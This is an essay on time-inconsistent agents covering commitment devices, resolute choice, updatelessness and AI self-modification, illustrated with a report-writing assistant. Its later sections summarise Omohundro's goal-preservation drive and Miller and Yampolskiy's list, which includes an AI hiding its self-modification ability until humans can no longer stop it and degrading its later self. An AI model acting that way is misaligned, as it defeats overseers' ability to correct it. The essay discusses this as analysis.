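An agent that plans around its later self avoids the exponential growth in cost that a naive agent can face as the network gets larger. When the agents are collecting rewards instead of avoiding costs, the naive agent has the better worst case.

| Agent | Worst case with costs | Worst case with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exponentially more than the lowest cost | At least $1/b$ of the highest reward |
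| Sophisticated | At most $b$ times the lowest cost | An exponentially small share of the highest reward |

The network behind the bottom right-hand corner is shaped like a fan, with a path along its edge and a direct route to the goal from every point on the path. Choosing when to open a bottle of wine has the same structure. Suppose the wine is worth 1 now and becomes 1.9 times as good each year for ten years, and that its owner gives present pleasures double weight. In year nine he would open it, because the double weight on drinking it now exceeds the 1.9-fold gain from waiting a year. In year eight he foresees this, so he faces the same choice and would open it then. The same reasoning applies in every earlier year, so he opens the bottle at once and gets 1, when waiting ten years would have given him 613.

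A naive owner keeps the bottle because he expects to wait until year ten. He does not give in until year nine, when the wine is worth 323. His false belief helps him because it keeps him waiting while the wine improves.

Even with costs, foresight sometimes makes things worse. In another of the networks, with illustrative numbers and $b$ equal to 2, an agent can do 100 units of work now and then either 1 unit at the next step or 1.9 units a step later. It can also put everything off and do 201.8 units in total. The naive agent starts now, intending to finish with the 1 unit, but then delays and does 101.9 units. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so it scores starting now at $2 \times 100 + 1.9 = 201.9$, slightly more than 201.8. It therefore puts everything off and does almost twice as much work as the naive agent, to avoid a delay that would have added 0.9 units.

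A larger reward can also make an agent refuse a task it would have accepted for less. Suppose a task begins with 3 units of effort, after which the agent can finish with 3 more or put off the rest until it takes 5. With $b$ still at 2, the agent accepts the task for a reward of 9, refuses it for 10, and accepts it again for 11. At 9, the agent knows it would never do the delayed work, because those 5 units would feel like 10. It can therefore rely on itself to finish promptly, so the low reward acts as a commitment device. At 10, the delayed work becomes just worth doing, so the agent would delay after the first step. When it decides whether to start, the whole task therefore feels like 11 units, which is more than the reward.

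The wine example also shows how effective a small commitment can be. An owner who removes the option of opening the bottle in year nine will have to wait for year ten if he gets that far. In year eight he then compares 2 with 3.61, so he waits, as he does in every earlier year. Removing that one option raises his result from 1 to 613.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that deleting options can help in any network, though their general guarantee is far weaker. In a network of $n$ points, where $n$ exceeds $b$, deleting at most a fraction $2/k$ of the steps is enough to secure at least $n^{-k}$ of the original best reward, for any $k$ above 2. This guaranteed share shrinks more slowly than an exponential as tasks grow, but it is close to zero for a task of ordinary size. Adding shortcuts that skip intermediate decisions guarantees a larger share, $1/(bn)$, which is 1/200 for a hundred points when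 $b$ is 2. All these bounds describe worst cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how sophisticated agents do on average.

### Keeping options open

Because commitment can achieve so much, Strotz tried to explain why people don't use it more. He argued that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay to keep a wider range of choices.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the deadline will put it under pressure. If $p$ is the chance that it will, starting the long report without a device is worth $7.6 - 3.1p$ to the calm assistant, because pressure turns A into B-minus. Using the device guarantees 6.6, so the assistant should skip the device if $p$ is below about 0.32. If no device is available, it should start the long report when $p$ is below about 0.61 and otherwise deliver S.

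*Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) uses a general model with this structure, called Random Strotz. The agent is certain what it wants now but uncertain which tastes it will act on later. It values a set of options by the average worth of what it expects to pick, judged by its present preferences. Such an agent never gains from keeping more options open, so it would accept any free device. The assistant turns the device down at low values of $p$ only because of the price.

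Flexibility is useful when the later self may learn something that the earlier self would want it to act on. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that the sources for the long report are useless, so that the finished report scores 2 on both values. In that case, the calm assistant would also want to abandon it. Even if using the device subtracts no points, its expected score is now $7.6 - 5.6q$, and S is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.34. If the device subtracts one point, as originally assumed, S is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.16.

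An ideal commitment device would bind the assistant only if the sources were good. But someone has to judge the sources, and if the hurried assistant does so, it has a reason to find fault with them.

### Partial foresight

Most agents probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. The usual model gives an agent a true bias $b$ and a believed bias $b'$. A naive agent has $b' = 1$, meaning it expects to have no bias later, and a sophisticated agent has $b' = b$.

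An agent that slightly underestimates its future bias can do as badly as a completely naive one. Suppose the effort of a task grows by a factor of 1.95 each day for ten days, and the agent's true bias is 2, but it believes that from tomorrow its bias will be 1.9. Each day it prefers to wait, since 2 is more than 1.95, but expects to do the task tomorrow, since 1.9 is less than 1.95. It finishes on the last day with about 795 times the original effort. A fully sophisticated agent would do the task on the first or second day. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the effort of optimists can grow exponentially, while pessimists, who overestimate their bias, never spend more than $b'$ times the minimum effort, where $b'$ is the bias they expect to have.

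To plan well, the assistant has to predict its later choice, but it doesn't have to predict the exact weight behind it. If it expects the deadline to lower its weight on thoroughness from 0.7 to 0.5, which is half of the actual drop, it starts the long report and turns in B-minus, because 0.5 is still above the level at which it would give up. If it expects 0.4, it still underestimates the drop, but it correctly predicts that it would give up, so it delivers S.

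Le Yaouanq proposes a measure of foresight that relies on such predictions and needs no formula for the bias. The assistant could either start the long report as usual or accept a binding lottery that gives A with probability $\kappa$ and B-minus otherwise. The value of $\kappa$ at which it is indifferent is its estimate of how often it will finish. If it names 0.6 but finishes only two reports in ten, it is partly naive. The test assumes the agent is sure of its present preferences. If it isn't, it may turn down a commitment out of caution, which the measure would count as naivety.

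Foresight also affects what an agent chooses to find out. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) models someone who first divides a fixed amount of research between two attributes and then makes a decision based on the results. For example, a manager decides what to ask an applicant's referees and later sets the applicant's salary. Between the two stages, the weight of the second attribute is multiplied by $c$ with probability $p$. The weights here needn't sum to one, because they determine how strongly the decision responds to each finding.

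A naive manager divides her research as if her weights will stay the same. A sophisticated one acts as if the weight of the second attribute were already smaller, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\max\{\,1 - p(c-1)^2,\; 0\,\}}.$$

She therefore learns nothing about that attribute if $\sqrt{p}\,(c-1)$ is at least 1. This happens when the weight at least doubles if the change is certain, or at least triples if the change has a one in four chance. The research loses its value because the later self overreacts to it. If she gives a finding twice the weight she should, she overshoots the right decision by as much as she would have fallen short of it without the finding, so the research is worth nothing to the earlier self.

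Where the two managers' research differs, the sophisticated one does better when judged by the original weights. The naive one does better when judged by the later weights if the change was an increase, because she has learned more about an attribute that now matters more. Benkert and colleagues leave the choice of standard open, but suggest that the original weights seem right if the change came from giving in to temptation, and the later weights if it came from new circumstances, such as illness or becoming a parent.

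## Keeping to the plan

A resolute agent carries out the plan it adopted, even at a decision where it would choose differently without the plan. The resolute assistant starts the long report to get A, just as the naive one does. Near the deadline it still scores B-minus at 6.5 and A at only 4.4, but it finishes the report.

A sophisticated assistant with a device that forces it to finish gets only A-minus, which is one point worse than A on each value. A resolute assistant finishes without the device and gets A, but its hurried self gives up 2.1 points by that self's own weights.

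### Three reasons to keep a plan

Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman give different reasons for keeping to a plan that the agent's present preferences don't favour.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better harvesting the two fields together than working alone. But the farmer with the earlier crop is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. The neighbour sees this and refuses to help, so they both harvest alone.

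The farmer could get help by sincerely assuring others that he will return it, but he can't be sincere while he expects to have good reason not to. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about what counts as a good reason. He thinks we should judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best. Its benefits include whatever it makes possible, such as an assurance that other people believe. On this view, returning the help is rational, even though by then doing so only makes the farmer worse off.

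According to Gauthier, an agent should honour an assurance if and only if, when the time comes, doing so will leave him better off than if he had never given it. For example, a man who promised to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that he needed the time to prepare for a job interview, may stay away. But someone who offered $100 for something he could have bought for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to him.

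McClennen, who defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, also assesses the procedure by its results. DesRoches writes in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* that McClennen considers resolve rational only when both the present and future selves gain something they would otherwise lose. In DesRoches's example, Joe wants to choose fruit at a cafeteria but knows the cake will tempt him. A sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water beforehand to dull his craving, which makes him uncomfortable. A resolute Joe gets the fruit without the discomfort, and he prefers this both before he enters and when he chooses. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen uses this shared benefit to explain why the later self would respect a resolution it didn't make.

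According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks people can achieve complex goals only if they take their plans seriously. This means keeping to a plan unless there is a problem with it, and considering how they will feel about their choice once the plan is over. If they would regret abandoning the plan, they usually have reason to keep to it, although Bratman accepts that regret is sometimes misguided.

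Bratman's condition therefore depends on the agent's weights after the decision. The assistant will regret B-minus if it becomes calm again once it has turned in its report, but not if one deadline follows another and it never becomes calm. Hedden's nobleman, who stays on the right for the rest of his life, would not regret abandoning the plans of his youth.

### When both selves gain

McClennen's condition and Gauthier's test both depend on what the assistant would have done without its resolution. The table compares each possibility with A, which scores 7.6 when the assistant is calm and 4.4 when it is near the deadline.

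| Without resolve, the assistant would | Result | Score when calm | Score near the deadline | Do both selves prefer A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the device | A-minus | 6.6 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Plan around its later self, with no device | S | 5.7 | 5.3 | No |
| Choose naively | B-minus | 4.5 | 6.5 | No |

Resolving to finish the report benefits both selves only when it replaces the device. If the assistant would have delivered S without the resolution, the hurried self wishes it had never made the resolution. McClennen's condition then fails, and by Gauthier's test the assistant should abandon the report. The calm assistant can foresee this, so it can't sincerely resolve to finish, and it delivers S.

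The assistant would have reason to be resolute even without a device if its alternatives were worse. Suppose B isn't available and the medium report scores only 5 on thoroughness and 4 on speed. A sophisticated assistant would deliver the medium report, which scores 4.7 on its calm weights, because it expects to abandon the long one and get 4.5. Near the deadline, the medium report scores 4.3, slightly less than A. Both selves would then prefer finishing the long report to never having resolved to write it, so Gauthier and McClennen would tell the assistant to finish, even though B-minus still scores 2.1 points higher than A.

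*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an example with this structure. Someone wants to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break, but knows they will then want to watch a second and neglect their work. If they take this into account when planning, they watch nothing, even though they prefer one episode to none at every point, including the moment of temptation.

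### The case against following a plan

Even when both selves prefer A to the result without a resolution, the hurried self has an option it likes more. The main objection to resolute choice runs as follows:

1. Near the deadline, the assistant can only finish the report and get A or abandon it and get B-minus.
2. Its scores for A and B-minus reflect everything it now cares about.
3. By those scores, B-minus is better by 2.1 points.
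4. The assistant adopted the plan for the sake of its result, and it now thinks that abandoning the plan has a better result.
5. The plan therefore gives it no reason to finish.

Gustafsson (2022) defends this reasoning in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He considers Gauthier's reply that keeping to the plan is better than never having adopted it. He argues that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that the agent can no longer choose never to have adopted it. Near the deadline, the only alternative to finishing is B-minus.

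The objection assumes that what an agent should do depends only on the outcomes it can still reach. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. A resolute agent rejects it, because two agents with the same remaining options might have to choose differently if they had made different plans.

One might defend resolve by saying that adopting a plan changes the agent's later preferences, so that it no longer has to choose against them. For example, the assistant's plan might keep its weight on thoroughness above 0.46, the threshold for finishing. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid a loss, the original preferences still look irrational. He adds that changing one's preferences by making a plan is an option the original problem didn't include. If that option had serious enough drawbacks, the agent would refuse it and face the original problem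 again.

He makes the same reply to the idea that an agent can't break a plan it has adopted. That would make planning a form of precommitment, and it also seems false, since people can break their plans.

Another possibility is that the agent cares about keeping its plans. Suppose the assistant has a third value, which gives finishing as planned a score of 10 and abandoning the report a score of 0, while thoroughness and speed share the remaining weight in their usual ratio. The assistant will finish if plan-keeping has a weight $w$ such that

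$$4.4(1-w) + 10w > 6.5(1-w),$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 0.17. It then finishes because finishing has the higher score, so it isn't choosing against its preferences.

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to value keeping to a plan for its own sake once the original reasons for it have gone. He would also object if the assistant rejected B-minus because it could once have had B. B is no longer available whatever the assistant does, so its loss is a sunk cost. He thinks it makes no difference to call the wish to be steadfast a second-order preference (a preference about one's preferences), because an agent's overall preferences should already include it.

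The weakest form of resolve is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. This could help an agent that can't rank its options, but not the hurried assistant, which prefers B-minus to A.

Gustafsson aims to show that resolve can't defend certain patterns of preference against the charge of irrationality, and his cases hold the agent's preferences fixed. Some of his replies therefore matter less to someone designing an assistant. If adding a third value makes the assistant finish its reports, the designer need not mind that its original preferences were irrational. But the objection to choosing against one's own preferences still applies to an assistant that finishes its reports without that value.

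### When the later self has a different aim

Gauthier's argument works best when preferences stay the same. His farmers always prefer helping each other to harvesting alone, so they can judge every way of deliberating by the same standard. *Assure and Threaten* sets aside cases in which someone changes their mind because their values or priorities have changed.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* says the argument fails in those cases. If an agent's preferences are the standard for judging its procedures, a change in preferences also changes which procedure is best. The calm assistant thinks the best procedure is one that finishes the long report, while the hurried assistant thinks the best one would have delivered B, which it scores at 7.5. The two selves therefore still disagree when they judge procedures instead of acts.

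The paper also reports that Gauthier had doubts of his own by 1997. He thought part of the reason for cooperating with other people is that we see them as ends in themselves, but that we don't see our earlier selves this way.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers two rules for choosing a plan. The first is to choose a plan that the agent will consider best at every time the plan covers. The assistant has no such plan, since its calm self favours A and its hurried self favours B. The second, which he attributes to McClennen, is to choose the plan that looks best at the start and follow it exactly. Pettigrew objects that someone who made such a plan for their whole life could never form new preferences and act on them. He doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much power.

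Pettigrew's example of adopting a child shows why people shouldn't always act on their earlier preferences. Someone may now prefer a life with plenty of time for friends and volunteering, but expect to value parenthood more if they adopt. Few people would say that a new parent must keep acting on the preferences they had before adopting. Pettigrew suggests that we tend to favor the earlier preferences in cases of temptation because they soon return.

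Pettigrew himself handles such lasting changes by averaging the scores of all the selves. If the assistant's two selves count equally, B scores 6.5 and A scores 6.0. A scores higher only if the calm self gets at least about 60 per cent of the weight in the average. Even when the calm self's scores count, averaging may therefore favour dropping the plan that a resolute assistant would keep.

One defense of the plan is that the agent has a stable standard despite its changing preferences. Joe's case is persuasive partly because DesRoches gives him a lasting commitment to his health, so the craving for cake doesn't change what he values. But *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* points out that a stable standard makes most of the argument for resolve unnecessary. If the calm weights are the assistant's true standard, it should finish the report simply because A is better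 by that standard. If its true standard changes with the deadline, the original difficulty remains.

### The toxin puzzle and Bratman's later view

Defenders of resolve have a stronger reply when making a plan has benefits of its own. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would be in their account the next morning, and they could keep it whether or not they drank. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

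By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make the person ill. Someone who always picks the best remaining act knows in advance that they won't drink it, so they can't intend to and don't get the money. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a rational person would plan to drink the toxin and then drink it, because people who decide this way do better.

Many people find this conclusion absurd and count it against the theory. Bratman's condition about regret doesn't seem to support drinking either, since a person who has the million dollars and doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret. But a person who expects not to drink the toxin can't form the intention to drink it.

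The puzzle doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because the person's preferences don't change. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, they prefer a million dollars and a day's illness to neither. The hurried assistant, by contrast, would rather have delivered S than finish the long report. So someone could accept that drinking the toxin is rational and still deny that the assistant should finish the report.

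The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that Bratman, in some of his more recent work, moves away from the idea that rational agents act against their present preferences. He suggests that when rationality favours keeping to a plan, there may be "rational pressure" on the agent to change its preferences. This would mean that the assistant ought to raise its weight on thoroughness from 0.3 to above 0.46, and it would then want to finish.

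Bratman's suggestion avoids the objection that a resolute agent chooses an option it likes less. But the assistant could also remove the conflict by dropping the plan, so Bratman still needs a reason to favour the plan over the preference. The value of planning and the prospect of regret might be such reasons if the assistant will soon be calm again.

The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much. In their example, someone takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never prevents them from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. In their view, the person has to stop in time but can do so at any of many suitable moments, whether or not they planned to. This makes sense if the person still wants to finish the memo, but it gives the hurried assistant no reason to finish its report, because at its present weights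 it would rather turn in B-minus.

### Resolve in a machine

A programmer could make an assistant resolute by having it choose a policy at the start and then execute it without consulting its value weights again. Alternatively, the assistant could evaluate its options at every decision but have a disposition to keep its plans, which would have to outweigh whatever else it cares about. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds a similar ambiguity in McClennen's book, where resolve sometimes seems to be an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to earlier parts of the decision problem.

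The stored policy largely avoids the objection about acting against present preferences, because the program makes no new choice near the deadline. It is a form of precommitment that requires no sacrifice, and a sophisticated assistant would also use it if it could.

A disposition to keep to the plan is less reliable. The plan-keeping value needed about 17 per cent of the total weight to outweigh the ordinary deadline, but it would need about 32 per cent if a harsher deadline left thoroughness with only a ninth of the weight of speed. The weight on plan-keeping might also change with the situation. In shard theory's terms, plan-keeping would be another shard, which could be inactive when the assistant needed it.

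A long task gives the disposition many chances to fail. If it has a 95 per cent chance of holding at each of twenty independent decisions, the assistant finishes only about 36 per cent of its long reports. If the assistant turns in B-minus whenever the disposition fails, the calm self can expect a score of about 5.6, so it would do slightly better to deliver S.

Updateless agents also keep to a single policy, the one they would have chosen before learning what situation they are in. The usual example is a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid him on heads. Assuming his predictions are accurate, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, but an updateless agent still pays because the policy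 of paying was better before the toss.

The coin changes what the agent knows, while the deadline changes the assistant's weights without giving it new information. Being updateless about facts therefore isn't enough to make the assistant finish. It must also score its policies by its calm weights, even near the deadline. Critics of resolute choice can question this just as they question keeping to the earlier self's plan.

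Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who defends updatelessness in the discussion, says that an updateless agent still learns, but reacts to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. The assistant's policy could be to finish the long report unless its sources turn out to be useless, in which case it turns in B-minus. If $q$ is the chance that the sources are useless, the calm assistant expects this policy to score $7.6 - 3.1q$, which is better than S until $q$ exceeds about 0.61. The limit is much lower for a device that forces the assistant to finish regardless.

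The essay's author replied that the earlier self still has to decide which information its later actions should depend on, and it may decide badly because it knows less. He was mostly concerned with bargaining between several agents, where the others can exploit an agent that responds to what it learns about them. A lone assistant doesn't face that danger, but its policy can still fail if the calm self misjudged what it would encounter.

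Participants also discussed what makes a decision procedure stable. One pointed out that a sophisticated agent is dynamically consistent in a common philosophical sense even though it refuses to pay on heads, because it never makes a plan that it will later abandon. Another proposed asking whether an agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would keep it. A sophisticated agent would not, because before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

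The sophisticated assistant also fails this test. While calm, it would make itself resolute for the same reason it would use a precommitment device, but near the deadline it would undo the change if it could.

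## Agents that fix their own weights

An agent that can rewrite its own program has a more thorough remedy than a commitment device or a resolution. While calm, the assistant could fix its weights permanently at 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for speed. Near the deadline, it would still score A at 7.6 and B-minus at 4.5, so it would finish the long report without acting against its preferences.

An agent that fixes its own weights is self-modifying, meaning that it changes its own values, weights or decision procedure. People can change themselves this way only slowly and unreliably. An AI system that could edit its own code might do it in one step, and some researchers have argued that a capable system would choose to.

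### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to turn their goals into explicit utility functions, unless something counteracts these tendencies. He also expected almost all of them to protect those functions from change.

Omohundro's argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) starts from the fact that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps it permanently, but a slight change of goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. For example, an arsonist might persuade a book-loving agent to adopt book burning as a goal. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change while it still loves books.

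Omohundro recognised that realistic systems have several goals. A machine that plays both chess and checkers needs a way to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function can provide it. He expected a self-improving system to remove its own inconsistencies even if nobody was exploiting them. Competitors create pressure to fix only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that examines its own design can look for all of them.

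The argument implies that an agent with shifting weights has to change its code to protect its present goals. Omohundro's book lover keeps its goals by leaving its program alone, but the assistant's program includes the rule that swaps its weights near a deadline. If the calm assistant leaves that rule in place, it will pursue different goals when the deadline nears.

### Freezing a hyperbolic discounter

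Miller and Yampolskiy analyze such a change in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. They build on one of the exceptions Omohundro allowed, in which an agent changes its utility function to influence others. For example, an agent might make itself want revenge even when revenge would harm it, and let potential attackers see this. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent with inconsistent preferences could change its utility function to influence its own later selves in the same way.

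The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ days away a weight of $1/(1+t)$. On Monday, it can plan to take a reward of 16 on Tuesday or wait for 30 on Wednesday. It values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

The agent can prevent this by changing the weight to

$$\frac{1}{1+t+m},$$

where $m$ is the number of periods since it made the change. If it does so on Monday, $m$ is 1 on Tuesday. The two sums are then still worth 8 and 10, and it waits.

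The frozen agent will look more and more patient. On the Monday it freezes its weights, it counts the next day half as much as the present one, but a hundred days later it counts the next day about 99 per cent as much, because it is still discounting from that Monday. If it had frozen its weights on Tuesday instead, it would have kept those of a self that prefers the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent can't simply accept its later self's choices. The agent's utility function already sets how much each period should count, so if the agent were content with its later weights, those would be its present weights too. This seems right for an agent that cares only about outcomes. But an agent could also care about leaving its later self free to choose, even if it disagrees with what that self will choose.

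They give several reasons why an AI might not freeze its preferences, or not at once:

- Its creators may have blocked such changes.
- It may dislike changing itself, or be unable to remove a conflict without giving up one of its goals. They compare someone who wants a very charitable spouse but expects to resent coming second to strangers. To remove the resentment, this person might have to stop minding neglect by someone they love.
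- It may have other ways to control its later self. It could even reduce that self's intelligence or corrupt its information, so that following the old plan becomes the safest thing to do.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer stop it.
- It may have something more urgent to do. If it is racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, a delay of a few nanoseconds loses some of them for good.
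- It may not have a reliable clock. The formula needs to know how much time has passed, and under relativity a later self could alter this by travelling very fast or staying near a black hole.

Hiding and urgency would only postpone the change. The problem with clocks doesn't affect the assistant, because fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 don't refer to time. The other reasons could prevent the change permanently, although an agent that controls its later self by damaging it also makes that self less able to carry out the plan.

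### What the agent has to foresee

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its goals intact. At every step, the agent in their model chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Its choices depend on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways of doing so.

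| Value function | Judges future outcomes by | Expects future choices to follow | Attitude to changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Seeks the change |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

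One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function. A hedonistic agent installs a function that gives every situation the maximum score, so it no longer has to win. A realistic agent foresees that this would make it play badly. Since it judges the result by its present goal of winning, it keeps its original function.

An ignorant agent sees no difference between the two, because it assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, whatever it changes. It might damage itself by accident.

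The same three methods would lead the assistant to treat its weights differently. If it were hedonistic and could choose any weights, it would put all the weight on thoroughness, even if it currently cared mostly about speed. Report A would then score 10, the highest score any report can get under any weights.

The naive assistant resembles the ignorant agent. It expects to get A, at 7.6, whether or not it fixes its weights, so it sees no reason to fix them. The sophisticated assistant evaluates the future realistically and expects 7.6 if it fixes its weights but only 5.7 if it doesn't, because it will then have to settle for S. An assistant therefore has a motive to remove its inconsistency only if it can forecast that inconsistency accurately.

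Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with the best policy according to the realistic method, every policy it later adopts will also choose well by its original utility function. The agent never adopts a policy that would choose worse after some possible observation, because a realistic evaluation includes that loss and so gives the old policy a higher score. It may still make harmless changes, such as ones that speed up its calculations.

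*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly shows that an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value will not choose to change its utility function or the way it discounts time. Everitt and colleagues do not require a strict increase, so their result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Neither result means that the assistant would leave its weights alone. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent discounts at a constant rate and that its utility function changes only if the agent chooses, but the assistant's weights change by themselves. A realistic assistant would modify itself once to stop the shift, and from then on it would have stable goals, as the theorem assumes.

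### The self that acts first

The calm assistant wants to make its own weights permanent, but the hurried assistant would instead fix them at 0.3 and 0.7. It would then deliver a quick report every time, which the hurried self scores at 7.5 and the calm self at 5.5. The outcome depends on which self is first able to make the change. Omohundro's argument applies equally to both, because each would be protecting the goals it has at the time.

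The calm self would refuse a compromise of equal weights. Those weights lead to B, which is worth 5.5 to the calm self, and it can already secure 5.7 by delivering S.

Other fixed weights don't produce a compromise either. If $w$ is the weight on thoroughness, A scores $2+8w$, S scores $5+w$ and B scores $9-5w$. A scores highest when $w$ is above 7/13, or about 0.54, and B scores highest when it is below, so S never wins. With any fixed weights for this task, one self gets its favourite of the three reports and the other gets its least favourite.

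A binding lottery between A and B, like the one both selves preferred to S, offers an intermediate option. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin while calm, then finishes a long report after heads and delivers B after tails. The coin toss is worth 6.55 to the calm self and 5.95 to the hurried self, so both would again prefer it to S.

The coin can be biased. If the chance of A is $p$, the flip is worth $5.5+2.1p$ to the calm self and $7.5-3.1p$ to the hurried one. Both prefer it to S when $p$ is between about 0.10 and 0.71. Within this range, the calm self prefers a higher $p$ and the hurried self a lower one. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, sets $p$ at about 0.4.

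However, the hurried self isn't there to bargain when the calm self makes the decision. The agreement also needs enforcement, which the assistant could provide by modifying itself to fix its calm weights whenever the coin landed heads. But an assistant that can do this can also fix them without tossing a coin and get A for certain, so its calm self has no reason to offer the agreement.

The calm self would have a reason to offer a contract if it were unsure whether it would act first. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be calm or hurried when it gains the ability to modify itself, and whichever self is present at that point fixes its own weights. Before the assistant knows which self that will be, it faces an even chance of A or B, the same as in the fair coin flip.

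### Contracts among internal values

In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell apply the idea of a contract to the parts of a single agent. They consider agents with incomplete preferences, which can't rank some pairs of options and don't regard them as equally good either. Such an agent can be thought of as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade that would make things worse by that function. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents would do better to make binding agreements, which would complete the agent's preferences.

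To illustrate this, suppose the assistant's two selves sit on the committee at the same time, and the committee has S. Someone offers to exchange S for B, and will then offer to exchange B for the fuller medium report, F, which scores 9 on thoroughness and 4 on speed.

| Report | Calm member | Hurried member |
|---|---|---|
| S, medium report | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| B, quick report | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| F, fuller medium report | 7.5 | 5.5 |

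If the members consider only the current trade, the calm one vetoes exchanging S for B, and the committee keeps S even though both members prefer F. They would gain by agreeing in advance to trade S for B and then B for F, provided the hurried member can't veto the second trade once they have B.

The agreement can also involve chance. Suppose that, without a contract, the committee makes each trade with probability one half. It ends up with S half the time, and with B and F a quarter of the time each. Under a contract, it could always make the first trade, then keep B a quarter of the time and trade it for F the rest of the time. This moves the one-half probability of S to F and leaves the probability of B unchanged. The calm member's average rises from 6.1 to 7.0 and the hurried member's from 5.9 to 6.0.

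After enough such agreements, the committee would act as if it had a single utility function. The coin flip between A and B is also consistent with a single utility function, because an agent with a fixed weight of 7/13 on thoroughness is indifferent between A and B and prefers both to S.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule rather than from the incomplete preferences. He proposes instead that the agent never choose a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends at least as well by every utility function and better by at least one. The agent may choose freely among the rest. A committee that foresees both trades would then never end up with S, because F is better for both members. It could end up with either B or F and would still have no preference between them.

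If the committee doesn't foresee the second trade, it may keep S, but then it doesn't know that it missed F and has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that the argument works only when something with foresight, such as a designer, sets the preferences of an agent that lacks it. Even then, the designer needs to know which trades are likely. If improved versions of S and B are equally likely to become available, making the agent always favour S or always favour B doesn't reduce its chance of missing an improvement.

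Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know in advance which trades they will get, and that evolution or the training of a neural network could fill the role of the designer. Thornley thinks his rule can handle uncertainty, since an agent can predict what it would choose at each later point and treat its present options as lotteries. He hopes that incomplete preferences could help people keep the ability to shut an AI system down, but accepts as a weakness of this plan that an agent with no preference between two options has no clear reason to resist acquiring one.

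Thornley's rule would help the assistant only if the assistant consulted both selves' scores at every decision. If it did so and began the long report, the rule would forbid B-minus near the deadline, because both selves prefer B, which the assistant could have had. The assistant would therefore finish the report, much as a resolute agent would, and Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs would apply. An assistant that consults only its present weights has no gap in its preferences near the deadline. It prefers B-minus to A, so it would break any contract it could.

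### Giving each self a share

Pettigrew proposes averaging the scores of an agent's selves, regardless of what they would agree to. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that the present self must decide for. Because the assistant's scores are weighted sums, averaging them is equivalent to averaging its weights. If the calm self has a share $a$ in the decision, thoroughness gets a weight of $0.3+0.4a$. Equal shares give the compromise that the calm self would refuse.

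Pettigrew lets the weight given to each self depend on how closely it is connected to the present one, for example through shared memories, beliefs and values. The present self may also owe something to a past self whose sacrifices it benefits from. He thinks giving more weight to selves with similar values makes people less likely to feel alienated from their decisions.

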